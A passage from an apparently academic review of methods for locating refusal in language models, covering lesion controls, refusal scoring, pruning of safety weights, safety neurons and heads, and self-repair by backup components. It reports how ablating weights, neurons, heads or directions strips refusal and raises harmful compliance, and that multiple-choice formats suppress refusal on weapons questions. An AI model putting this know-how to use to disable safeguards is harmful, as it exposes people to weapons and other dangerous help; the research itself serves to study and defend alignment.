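Any large lesion will probably do some harm, so researchers need to compare it with a random lesion of the same size. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) made this comparison in a small Gemma model. Removing one type of attention weight from the early layers cut the average length of the model's replies from 27.4 to 2.9. Removing the same number of weights at random left the average at 27.3.

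The random lesion should match the targeted one in kind, position and size. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even when they usually refused the same questions in open-ended form. The researchers suspected that the attention heads that choose an answer letter were suppressing refusal.

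They ablated ten of these heads in Llama-3.1-8B. On questions the model had mostly refused in open-ended form, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, while the probability of a token that typically begins a refusal rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating ten random heads from the same layers changed little. This is good evidence that the chosen heads matter, though refusal remained unlikely even without them. The study also gives a reason not to measure refusal with multiple-choice scores at all.

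When the target is a direction in activation space, the equivalent control is a random direction of the same size. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) used this control in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*. One random draw may be unusually harmless or harmful, so researchers should average over several. *Artificial Aphasias* used three draws, which is enough for a gap as large as 2.9 versus 27.3. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) used 100 random directions to measure how much a model's weights could change while the model remained safe.

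Random lesions also help test whether refusal is fragile. If they reduce refusal while sparing arithmetic, refusal is probably easy to damage from almost anywhere, and the targeted lesion needs to have a clearly larger effect than the random ones to suggest a separate location.

### Scoring the refusals of a damaged model

The oldest way to score refusals is to search each reply for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and count everything else as compliance. This is especially risky after an ablation, because a model that produces gibberish no longer produces the phrases, so general damage looks like a selective loss of refusal. *REFLECTOR* (2026) gives the example of a model that outputs only "####". Phrase matching counts this as a successful attack, while the paper would call it a safe refusal. I think a localization study should count it as neither, since the model has lost the ability to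 answer as well as the ability to refuse.

Scoring methods also sometimes mistake other replies for refusals. Peng and colleagues noticed that a base model, which had no safety training, sometimes repeated the safety instructions in its prompt, and the phrase detector counted this as refusal. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which tested models on encoded prompts, the automatic judge counted replies as refusals when they only quoted the code back. If damage makes a model repeat its prompt more often, errors like these will raise its refusal score, and DD2 will no longer rule out a single component.

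Phrase matching has also become less reliable for detecting refusals. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) notes that Llama 2 refused in predictable words, whereas Qwen 3 starts its reasoning with "Okay," whether or not it goes on to refuse.

Many researchers now ask another model to judge the replies, but the results depend on the judge. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight evaluators to identical outputs from two Llama models. Some outputs came from models with a refusal direction ablated, and others from intact models attacked with an optimized prompt. All eight rated ablation far more effective than the prompt attack, but on Llama-3 the gap ranged from 58.1 to 91.0 percentage points across evaluators.

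One author labeled the 1,040 replies to the prompt attack by hand and found 48 successes. Phrase matching missed 7 of these and wrongly counted 27 other replies as successes. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 and wrongly counted 45, some of which were refusals that mentioned bombs. Nobody labeled the ablated models' replies by hand, so the study can't show which evaluator was most accurate on those.

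*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is more pessimistic about safety judges. Using 6,642 human labels, it found that their accuracy often fell close to chance when attacks distorted the replies or when the replies came from unfamiliar models. An ablated model may well be unfamiliar to the judge and produce distorted replies. But the people labeled only replies that another automatic judge had classed as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals, so judges should do better on an ordinary mixture of replies.

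Refusal may be easier to judge than harmful compliance. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three alternative judges agreed with the main ones on 94–95% of refusal labels and 85–91% of compliance labels. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two kinds of label covered different sets of prompts and judges can agree but still be wrong.

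A judge meant to detect harm may detect something simpler. The judge in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* flagged harm on 61–70% of harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, the harm rate it gave was almost exactly one minus the refusal rate. It was apparently flagging any reply that was not a refusal, which nobody would have noticed without the harmless prompts.

The most direct remedy is to score coherence separately. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, score an ablation over n replies as:

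(1/n) × Σ (1 − Mᵢ)Qᵢ

Mᵢ is 1 if reply i is a refusal and 0 otherwise, and Qᵢ is 1 if the reply is coherent and 0 otherwise. A reply therefore counts as a successful removal of refusal only if it is coherent. When the researchers ablated three or five directions at once in a small Qwen model, its replies became less coherent and the score fell. Counting only missing refusals would not have shown this loss of coherence.

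Researchers should check any scoring method on the damaged models too. For *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), one author labeled 240 replies from intact, pruned and retrained models without knowing which model wrote each. The study's phrase matcher gave the same label in 92% of cases and missed 12% of the refusals. Pruning reduced refusals of unsafe prompts from 66–97% to 29–51%, depending on the model family, a larger drop than errors of that size could explain. But the refusal rate alone doesn't distinguish harmful answers from nonsense among the remaining replies.

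## Removing weights, neurons and attention heads

A researcher with a sound way to score refusals still has to decide what to remove, what to put in its place, and how to pick candidates from billions of weights. Studies that made these choices differently have traced refusal to as few as one neuron and as many as about 20,000.

### The unit and its replacement

The word "neuron" has several meanings in this literature, so "1% of neurons" can mean different things in two studies. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* uses it in the usual sense, for one entry in the list of numbers that an MLP computes. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a single entry in a weight matrix. In Llama-2-7B, one neuron in the usual sense has about 12,000 such entries attached to it. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues,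 2026) uses it for one output of any of the MLP's three matrices. For the down projection, that output is one coordinate of the vector the MLP adds to the residual stream.

The simplest replacement value is zero. But activations are seldom zero in normal use, as Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, so later layers may receive input unlike any in training. If the model then performs badly, the cause may be the unusual input rather than the loss of the component.

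Replacing the activation with its average does less harm, though the average can also be an unusual value. If a head's output is always either strongly positive or strongly negative, its average may be near zero, a value the head never produces. Resampling avoids this by using the component's activation on another prompt. The choice of prompt matters, because an activation from a second harmful request may still carry the signal the experimenter meant to remove.

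Hanna and colleagues knew of no equivalent for weights. The weight-patching study of instruction following has since copied weights between two related models, but safety studies that prune weights normally set them to zero.

### Scoring the candidates

Researchers can't test billions of weights one at a time, so they rank components by a score that is quick to compute and ablate those at the top. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes two scores based on activations. The first is the average difference, on harmful prompts, between a neuron's activation in a safety-trained model and in its base model. The second compares how often the neuron is active on harmful versus harmless prompts.

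Another method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell harmful from harmless prompts using one component's activations. Wei and colleagues did this for all 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2-7B-chat. About half of the probes were over 95% accurate, and the worst reached 78%. Information about harm is evidently available almost everywhere in the model, so a probe's high accuracy is only weak evidence that refusal depends on that head.

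Wei and colleagues relied mainly on the SNIP score, which comes from research on making networks smaller. They recorded the model's own refusals of harmful requests and measured the loss on each one:

L = −log p(refusal | prompt)

The loss is low when the model gives the recorded refusal a high probability. The score of a weight Wᵢⱼ is then the average, over these examples, of

|Wᵢⱼ × ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ|

The derivative is the slope of the loss as the weight changes, and setting the weight to zero moves it by a distance Wᵢⱼ, so their product estimates how much removing the weight would change the loss. This estimate assumes a constant slope and is made for one weight at a time, so it can miss weights that matter only in combination. The score is an absolute value, so a weight that works against refusal can score as highly as one that supports it.

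### Pruning safety weights in Llama 2

Many weights that score highly on refusals also score highly on ordinary answers. Wei and colleagues computed a second set of scores on general instructions and took the difference between the two sets:

S(p,q) = Sˢ(q) − Sᵘ(p)

Sˢ(q) contains the q% of weights in each matrix row that score highest for safety, and Sᵘ(p) contains the p% that score highest for utility. Their set difference contains the weights in Sˢ(q) that are not in Sᵘ(p).

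They also tried removing directions from each layer's output instead of single weights. They found the few directions that best accounted for a layer's output during refusals (the safety directions), left alone any overlap with the main directions for ordinary answers (the utility directions), and removed the rest. If Πˢ and Πᵘ are the projections onto the safety and utility directions, they subtracted (I − Πᵘ)ΠˢW from a weight matrix W.

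The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful requests and six multiple-choice or yes/no tests.

| What the researchers removed | Harmful requests not refused | Mean task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0.58 |
| Top safety weights, without the set difference | Nearly all | About 0.35 |
| Set difference, 0.86% of weights | 6% | 0.58 |
| Set difference, 2.41% of weights | 92% | 0.51 |
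| Safety directions, at most 6 of 4,096 per matrix | 71% | 0.58 |

The damage to utility from Wei and colleagues' selective lesions, which they describe as mild, looks larger when scores are compared with guessing. Guessing would score about 0.375, because three of the six tests offer two possible answers and three offer four. A model at 0.35 therefore does no better than guessing, and a model at 0.51 has lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. Wei and colleagues also scored refusal by phrase matching, so some of the 92% may be general damage.

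Removing directions worked better, eliminating most refusals with no visible loss of accuracy. The results were weaker for the 13-billion-parameter model. At the settings that kept accuracy at 0.60 or more, the model did not refuse 30% to 41% of harmful requests. The one listed setting that raised this share to 91% lowered accuracy to 0.52.

### Selecting for the result

All of these results are single dissociations, which the set difference is designed to find. It selects weights that are important for safety, excluding those most important for utility, so removing the selected weights should damage safety and mostly spare utility if the scores work at all.

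Still, the result is not entirely circular, because Wei and colleagues tested refusal on requests they had not used for scoring and tested utility on different tasks from the general instructions. If refusal and utility had needed exactly the same weights to the same degree, the method should have failed. But they also tried many values of p and q and reported the combinations that did best on these tests. A stricter study would choose p and q on one set of prompts and report results on another.

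The study also omits random pruning from its main comparison, where it would be most useful, and uses other ways of choosing weights instead. Random pruning appears only in a separate experiment, where removing 10% of the weights was enough to bring accuracy below 0.5 and also made the model less safe.

Other results in the study suggest that the selected weights are only part of the mechanism. Removing fewer weights was enough to stop the model from refusing when the prompts were adversarial, and freezing the top safety weights gave little protection against later fine-tuning.

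### Looking for the reverse lesion

A double dissociation still requires a lesion that destroys another ability, such as arithmetic, and leaves refusal intact. Swapping the sets in the formula, to give Sᵘ(p) − Sˢ(q), could produce a candidate, but Wei and colleagues used the formula only in its original order.

They came fairly close to the reverse lesion in an experiment with another purpose. When they removed the weights with the *lowest* safety scores, the model went on refusing ordinary harmful requests even after losing about 55% of its weights. This is some evidence that other parts of the network don't implement the behavior, which is the part of a localization claim that people test least often. But their main results for this experiment include only models with accuracy above 0.5. That rule would exclude any model that had lost its utility and still refused, which is the case a double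 dissociation needs.

Yu and colleagues have a more direct candidate for where refusal sits. They studied three base models, which had no safety training but still refused between 16% and 48% of a set of harmful requests. They gave every MLP output an on/off switch and trained the switches to find a small set of outputs that could produce refusals alone, and without which the model would comply. The resulting "refusal circuit" was under 1% of the model. When they set all other MLP outputs to zero and left attention unchanged, the model refused every harmful request.

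Setting 99% of a model's MLP outputs to zero almost certainly destroys its utility, but this is not a clean reverse lesion, which would remove utility and leave refusal intact. The switches were trained without any reward for answering harmless requests, so a circuit that refused every request would do just as well. The circuit also refused two to six times as often as the intact model, which means the lesion raised refusal instead of sparing it. When damage can raise a score, a double dissociation does not rule out a single shared component.

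Their evidence on the other side is stronger. Ablating the circuit nearly eliminated refusal and raised harmful compliance on another benchmark from 33–48% to 88–91%. Random lesions of the same density had much smaller effects.

But when Yu and colleagues repeated the search on the same model, pairs of the resulting circuits shared, on average, only 26% of their combined components. They conclude that the model implements refusal redundantly. Another possibility is that refusal depends on the shared components and the search picks the rest more or less arbitrarily. Either way, a single run of the search does not identify *the* location of refusal.

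### Studies of safety neurons

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* tested whether a set of neurons was enough to produce safe behavior. The researchers copied activations from a safety-trained model into versions without that training. Copying the activations of about 20,000 neurons recovered over 90% of the improvement in safety, whereas copying those of random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer had no effect. This is good evidence that the chosen neurons carry much of what the training changed, though they are spread across many layers.

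Later studies removed far fewer. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) ablated 0.1% of MLP activations in eight Llama and Qwen models. Their refusal rates on 100 harmful prompts fell from between 78% and 93% to between 2% and 58%, and the replies remained coherent. But when a separate grader rated how harmful the replies were, scores rose by an average of only 6% for the Llama models, compared with 31% for the Qwen models. Many of the Llama replies apparently stopped being refusals without becoming harmful answers.

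*Perturbation Probing* (2026) suggests how this can happen. Ablating 50 neurons disrupted the model's stock wording for refusals, but ablating 500 did not remove its warnings about harm. The neurons for refusing requests about suicide and those for refusals in general had about two thirds in common, yet ablating the general neurons made refusals about suicide firmer. As with Shallice's blind spots, the two sets of neurons may be parts of one larger refusal system.

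*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) proposed the smallest location so far, and tested interventions on one MLP neuron in seven models. Showing that a neuron can control refusal does not show which parts of the network compute it.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) has some of the most careful controls. It studied ten models that process images and text. The experimenters used a probe to narrow the neurons to about a thousand candidates. They then replaced each candidate's activation with an average value and measured the change in the probability that the reply would open with a refusal. They did the same to 300 control neurons from outside the candidate set, spread over the layers in the same proportions as the candidates.

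At the usual 5% significance threshold, about 50 of the thousand neurons tested would pass by chance even if none affected refusal, so the study applied a correction designed to keep the expected share of false findings at 5% or less among the neurons it confirmed. The study's main weakness is its outcome measure, the first word of a reply, which is a poor guide to whether the model goes on to help.

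### Studies of safety heads

Results for attention heads conflict. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) ranked heads by how strongly their output pointed along a refusal direction, and found that masking a few was enough to bypass refusal. *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) ranked heads with probes. It compared removing the top 32 with removing 32 at random, and concluded that a small group of heads was critical for safety. Removing 64 also sharply reduced the model's general ability, so the effect was selective only up to a certain number of heads.

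In *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026), by contrast, zeroing up to 20 supposed safety heads changed at most one refusal in each of three models, and zeroing 20 random heads changed none. The scoring method may explain the difference, since a head can carry information about safety without refusal depending on it. Other heads may also have compensated for the zeroed ones.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identified attention heads that suppress refusal in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. These heads suppressed refusal at the end of the reasoning, and ablating 3% of them brought the rate of harmful replies below 10%. A study that ablates only the components with the largest positive effect on refusal would miss these heads. Refusal in these models seems to depend on a balance between heads, which is hard to describe as a location.

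### Controls from studies of language

Recent experiments that imitate brain injury in language models offer better designs, although none of them concerns safety. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a score much like SNIP to find weights that mattered in several languages and weights that mattered mainly in one. They set the top 1% of each group to zero, then measured how well the model's activations predicted brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French.

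Removing the shared weights reduced the accuracy of these predictions by about 60%, but it also wrecked the model's ability to predict text. In one case its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. The language-specific lesions were milder, and in the model shown as an example, each did the most damage to predictions for speakers of the matching language. This extends a double dissociation to three lesions and three outcomes. The English and French lesions also affected predictions for each other's speakers more than predictions for Chinese speakers, which suggests that the systems partly overlap rather than being fully separate.

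Cui and colleagues included random lesions of the same size, but recognized that this comparison is not enough, because a random lesion may do almost no damage of any kind. They recommend varying the size of the lesion and comparing lesions that harm overall language ability equally. To test Wei and colleagues' result this way, one would find another lesion that lowers task accuracy to 0.51 and check whether the model still refuses. If it does, general damage can't explain the loss of refusal that Wei and colleagues found.

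*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for attention heads whose removal made a model tell a story like a person with aphasia. It trained a classifier on patients' speech and added a category for "scrambles", such as endless loops and stray brackets, so that a general breakdown would not count as success. The search removed heads until the classifier gave the target type of aphasia a probability above 0.5, then restored any heads whose removal was unnecessary. It succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and aphasia type, and the other four produced scrambles.

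This success rate is weak evidence of what the heads normally do, because the search kept only lesions that produced the desired result. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the replies, which confirms that the speech looked aphasic but not that the heads have a corresponding function. The study therefore also tested the lesions on other tasks, and their effects carried over less reliably than the effects of steering. Safety studies could use the same check, for example by selecting heads using requests about weapons and testing the lesions on requests about fraud.

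Researchers also often use overlap between components as evidence. Wei and colleagues found that the top safety and utility weights overlapped less in MLPs than in attention, and inferred that MLPs keep safety and utility more separate. Hanna and colleagues show why such a comparison needs a baseline. For ten language tasks in five models, they found the smallest set of components and connections that could do each task with the rest disabled. Grammatical tasks shared little with tasks that required reasoning or knowledge, but they also shared little with one another.

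Low overlap therefore did not show that grammar had its own system. Hanna and colleagues found clearer evidence of a division when they tested whether the components for one task could perform another. Components for grammatical tasks did better on other grammatical tasks than on reasoning or knowledge. Yu and colleagues found that two searches for the same behavior in one model overlapped by only 0.26, which would be a sensible baseline for refusal.

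### Whether neurons are the right unit

Researchers at Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. They gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. If most neurons are like this, ablating one removes several unrelated functions at once, and removing only refusal would take luck. Many researchers turned instead to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a longer list of features.

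Opinion has since moved back towards neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), estimating that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and another 7% have two related jobs. He calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on what counts as one job.

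In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in a related Qwen model, which raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions of neurons also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, compared with random text, though some neurons had several unrelated roles. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

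These findings make it more reasonable to ablate whole neurons. They do not apply to Wei and colleagues' single weights, or to the down-projection outputs in Yu and colleagues' circuits, which are not neurons in this sense.

Readable neurons might also reduce the selection problem. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what made them fire and what they contributed to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. A researcher could choose candidates this way before testing whether refusal depends on them, so the effect on refusal would not influence the choice.

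Even if each neuron has one job, many neurons may share it. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A list of 50 safety neurons is therefore unlikely to include everything a large model uses to refuse, even if removing those 50 changes what it writes.

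## Checking whether other parts take over

If removing a component leaves refusals unchanged, refusal may not depend on it, or redundancy or compensation may be hiding its role. Redundancy means several components already do the same job in the intact model, so removing any one of them has little effect. Compensation means other components change their output after the removal and make up for some of the loss.

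### Two components that can each trigger refusal

Suppose a model refuses a request if either component A or component B flags it as harmful, and both normally flag harmful requests. These figures are invented to illustrate what an experimenter would find.

| Intervention | Requests | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | Harmful | 95% |
| A removed | Harmful | 95% |
| B removed | Harmful | 95% |
| A and B removed | Harmful | 3% |
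| None | Harmless | 2% |
| A's activation copied in from a harmful request | Harmless | 93% |
| B's activation copied in from a harmful request | Harmless | 93% |

When two components can compensate for each other, removing either one alone leaves refusal largely intact, so both look unimportant. Removing both shows that refusal depends on the pair, and patching shows that each is sufficient without the other.

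Suppose instead that B signals harm only when A is removed. The four results for harmful requests would be the same, but the last row would change, because B's activation in the intact model would carry no signal to copy. The most direct check is to record B's output on the same harmful request before and after removing A. If the output stays the same, B is redundant with A, and if it rises, B is compensating.

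A localization claim depends on whether B is redundant with A or held in reserve. If A and B are redundant, both are part of how the model normally refuses, so naming only A would be wrong. If B is a reserve, A produces the refusal in the intact model, but ablating A alone will not reveal this.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, deliberately built redundancy into models as a defense. They found a direction in Llama-3-8B's activations that refusal depended on, trained the model to refuse without it, and repeated this ten times, removing all the earlier directions each time. Three of the ten directions each made the model refuse over 90% of harmless requests when added alone. But removing all ten together raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%, so the model must have had another way to refuse that the search missed.

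They also trained a comparison model, removing only the newest direction each time. Several of its directions could induce refusals too, but removing all ten raised the rate of harmful answers to 97%. So even if we know that several components are each sufficient for refusal, we can't tell from that alone whether refusal would survive without them.

### Direct and total effects

Researchers can measure compensation by comparing two effects of the same ablation. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, each contributes a measurable amount to a token's logit. The *direct effect* of an ablation is the change in the logit when every other component keeps its original output. The *total effect* is the change when all later components recompute their outputs.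 Then:

compensation = total effect − direct effect

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of an attention head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Removing it has a direct effect of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, compensation is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network has made up for 60% of the loss.

This subtraction works best for components near the output. An early component may add almost nothing to the logit directly but supply information that later components depend on. Removing it then has a small direct effect and a large total effect, so the subtraction gives a negative number. The negative number indicates that later components worked less well without the early one, but it could hide some compensation among them.

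### Self-repair in Chinchilla 7B

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured both effects in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer Google DeepMind model. They used 1,209 prompts that the model could complete from factual knowledge, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn by replacing its output with the output it produced on other prompts, then measured how much every later layer contributed to the logit of the model's original answer.

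Removing an attention layer often caused a later attention layer to contribute more. For example, ablating layer 18 increased layer 20's contribution. Some late MLP layers, which normally lowered the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. These changes were strongest when the removed layer was in the middle of the network, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The total effect of removing such a layer was therefore less than a third of its direct contribution.

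Earlier researchers had suggested that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so might teach it to cope with missing parts. Chinchilla 7B shows self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

McGrath and colleagues also use two toy circuits to show that a total effect of zero can arise in different ways. In both, one component outputs 1 and a later component adds its own output. In the erasure circuit, the later component always cancels the earlier one, so the result is 1 − 1 = 0 before ablation and 0 + 0 = 0 after. In the self-repair circuit, the later component adds nothing until the earlier one is ablated, so the result is 1 + 0 = 1 before and 0 + 1 = 1 after. The earlier component's signal reaches the output only in the self-repair circuit.

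### What produces the repair

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair after removing single attention heads, using general text and several families of models. They found it for many heads in later layers, but it varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it more than made up for the missing head, and the model did better without it. They identified two causes besides backup heads, neither of which requires another component to take over the lost function.

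One is normalization, the rescaling step that a transformer applies to the residual stream before computing logits. It divides the stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number S′, which amplifies everything that remains:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

Suppose that the correct token has a logit of 10, the direct effect is −0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, even though no other component has responded. By Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate, normalization accounts for up to around 30% of self-repair on average. Zeroing a head's output can change the size of the stream especially strongly. In one model, zeroing a head that had contributed positively to the correct token's logit sometimes increased that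 logit.

The other cause is neurons that erase earlier signals. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, and the missing 0.7 looks like repair. A few neurons often produced much of this effect, but they differed from prompt to prompt. For one head, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

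Backup heads are the form of self-repair closest to what people usually imagine. The best-known case is in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, which can complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads do most of the copying of the name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing all three reduced the gap between the logits for the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68.

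Gong and colleagues then removed the three main heads again, but held the eight backups at the outputs they had in the intact model. The gap shrank by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups' response had been preserving the behavior.

"Backup" may still be a misleading name. Rushing and Nanda point out that these heads also copy names in ordinary text, when nothing has been removed. They hypothesize that an earlier part of the model may write a signal that a name needs copying, and that the first head able to copy it does so and clears the signal. If that head is missing, the signal remains for the next one. They also note evidence against this hypothesis, including heads whose removal no other part of the model seems to compensate for.

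### Whether anything switches on

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation is already present before the ablation. They asked four open models whether simple factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers changed these neurons' signal in steps, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured what later components contributed. Most contributions followed a straight line:

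E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the main signal is neutral, and γ is a fixed slope. If own is 0.2, γ is −0.5 and the main signal is 1, the component contributes −0.3 in the intact model, slightly opposing the right answer. When an ablation removes the main signal, the component contributes 0.2. It follows the same rule in both cases, even though the change looks like compensation for the ablation.

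Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two intermediate strengths fairly well, whereas a reserve that switched on only after serious damage would give a flat line followed by a rise. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the responses the researchers checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate, though the two studies used different tasks and interventions.

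This weakens the distinction between redundancy and compensation, since the weights fix how a component will respond before anyone damages the model. The distinction still matters in practice because the component's output on a given prompt does change, and an experimenter who measures only the intact model may miss that change. The result also may not extend to other behaviors, such as refusal, because Ahmad and colleagues studied a single-word answer and chose later components whose outputs promoted or suppressed words related to truth.

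### Backups for refusal

In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, refusals continued after the apparent safety heads were removed. One possible reason is that other parts of the network took over. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) offers some support for this explanation. It reports redundancy among the features behind refusal, so another may become active when one is removed.

The most systematic measurements come from *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, which studied ten models that process images and text. After finding a set of neurons that affected refusal, the researchers held them at their average values for safe requests and repeated the search on the altered model. The first of three rounds found only 38–78% of the neurons found across all three.

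| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76 | 22 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 50 | 55 | 25 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64 | 29 | 30 |

The search seems to have been nearly finished in the first model but not in Gemma, where the third round found as many neurons as the second. Some neurons found in later rounds may not be backups, because a neuron could narrowly miss the statistical threshold in one round and pass it in the next. Repeating the search without silencing any neurons would show how often this happens.

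Ablating the neurons from all three rounds reduced refusals of direct harmful requests from 93% to 6% in Qwen3-VL-2B, but only from 98% to 90% in Qwen3.5-9B. These neurons therefore seem to include most of what refusal depends on in the smaller model. In the larger one, refusal must also depend on something else, which could be further backups or a mechanism that a search for single neurons can't find.

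Low overlap between circuits can also be weak evidence of redundancy. Yu and colleagues inferred redundancy from it in their refusal circuits, but ablating a single circuit nearly eliminated refusal. That would not have happened if a second, independent circuit had been able to take over. The circuits must share something essential, or ablating one must disrupt the other.

Self-repair is usually incomplete, which limits how much it distorts ablation results. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components tend to matter far more than the rest, so an important one may still stand out even when self-repair hides much of its effect. A ranking of components is most likely to be wrong near the cutoff for importance, or where the repair is nearly total.

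### A double dissociation caused by backups

Backups can also make two behaviors look separate when they normally use the same parts. In Chater's example, an injured right hand stops someone writing but not picking fruit. Chater then adds a leg injury. People normally stand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit, but someone with injured legs can still write from a chair and can't pick fruit. Together, the two injuries produce a perfect double dissociation between tasks that healthy people do with the same hand and the same legs.

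In a hypothetical equivalent in a language model, refusal and arithmetic might both normally use components M₁ and M₂, but refusal would have a backup for M₁ and arithmetic would have one for M₂.

| | Refusal | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| M₁ removed | 94% | 5% |
| M₂ removed | 4% | 89% |
| M₁ and its backup removed | 3% | 5% |
| M₂ and its backup removed | 4% | 6% |

The first two rows pass the test of comparing lesions down each column. Removing more of M₁ or M₂ would not help, because the removal is already complete. The dissociation correctly shows what each behavior needs but misrepresents what each normally uses, and only the last two rows reveal the error.

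*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found one direction in Gemma-2-9B whose removal mainly affected refusals of harmful requests, and another whose removal mainly affected refusals in a category labeled self-referential. This could mean that the model has two separate refusal circuits, or two detectors that feed a shared refusal mechanism. Chater's argument adds a third possibility, that both kinds of refusal use both directions but have different backups.

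The researchers repeated the ablations at three depths. At layer 9, removing the harmful-request direction barely changed compliance with harmful requests (+0.05), while removing the other direction had a clearer effect on its own category (+0.35). By layer 20, removing either direction had a noticeable effect. At layer 31, removing the harmful-request direction also affected the other category, which is consistent with the two categories sharing a stage near the output. The effect at layer 9 may have been weak because the model had not yet formed the harm signal there, or because later layers rebuilt it.

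### Removing, freezing or disabling the backup

The simplest remedy is to remove several components together and compare the result with the sum of their separate effects. For A and B in the first example, the interaction is

92 − 0 − 0 = 92 percentage points

since removing both lowers refusals from 95% to 3% and removing either does nothing. Gong and colleagues found the same kind of excess in GPT-2 small, where removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added up to.

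Refusal rates can exaggerate an interaction between two lesions. If refusal collapses only when the underlying signal falls below a threshold, two unrelated lesions may each weaken that signal without changing the rate, but together bring it below the threshold. Logits can show the smaller losses before the collapse.

The number of combinations is a bigger obstacle. A model with 1,024 attention heads has 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples. Gong and colleagues avoid testing most of these by starting from a set of components already known to matter. They ablate each remaining head once with that set present and once with it removed, then rank the heads by how much their effect grows when the set is removed. The number of ablations therefore rises only in proportion to the number of heads.

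On the name-copying task, their method scored a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model alone. But the method depends on which heads they remove first. When they removed other sets of three heads, which damaged performance by a similar amount, it ranked the backups no better than chance.

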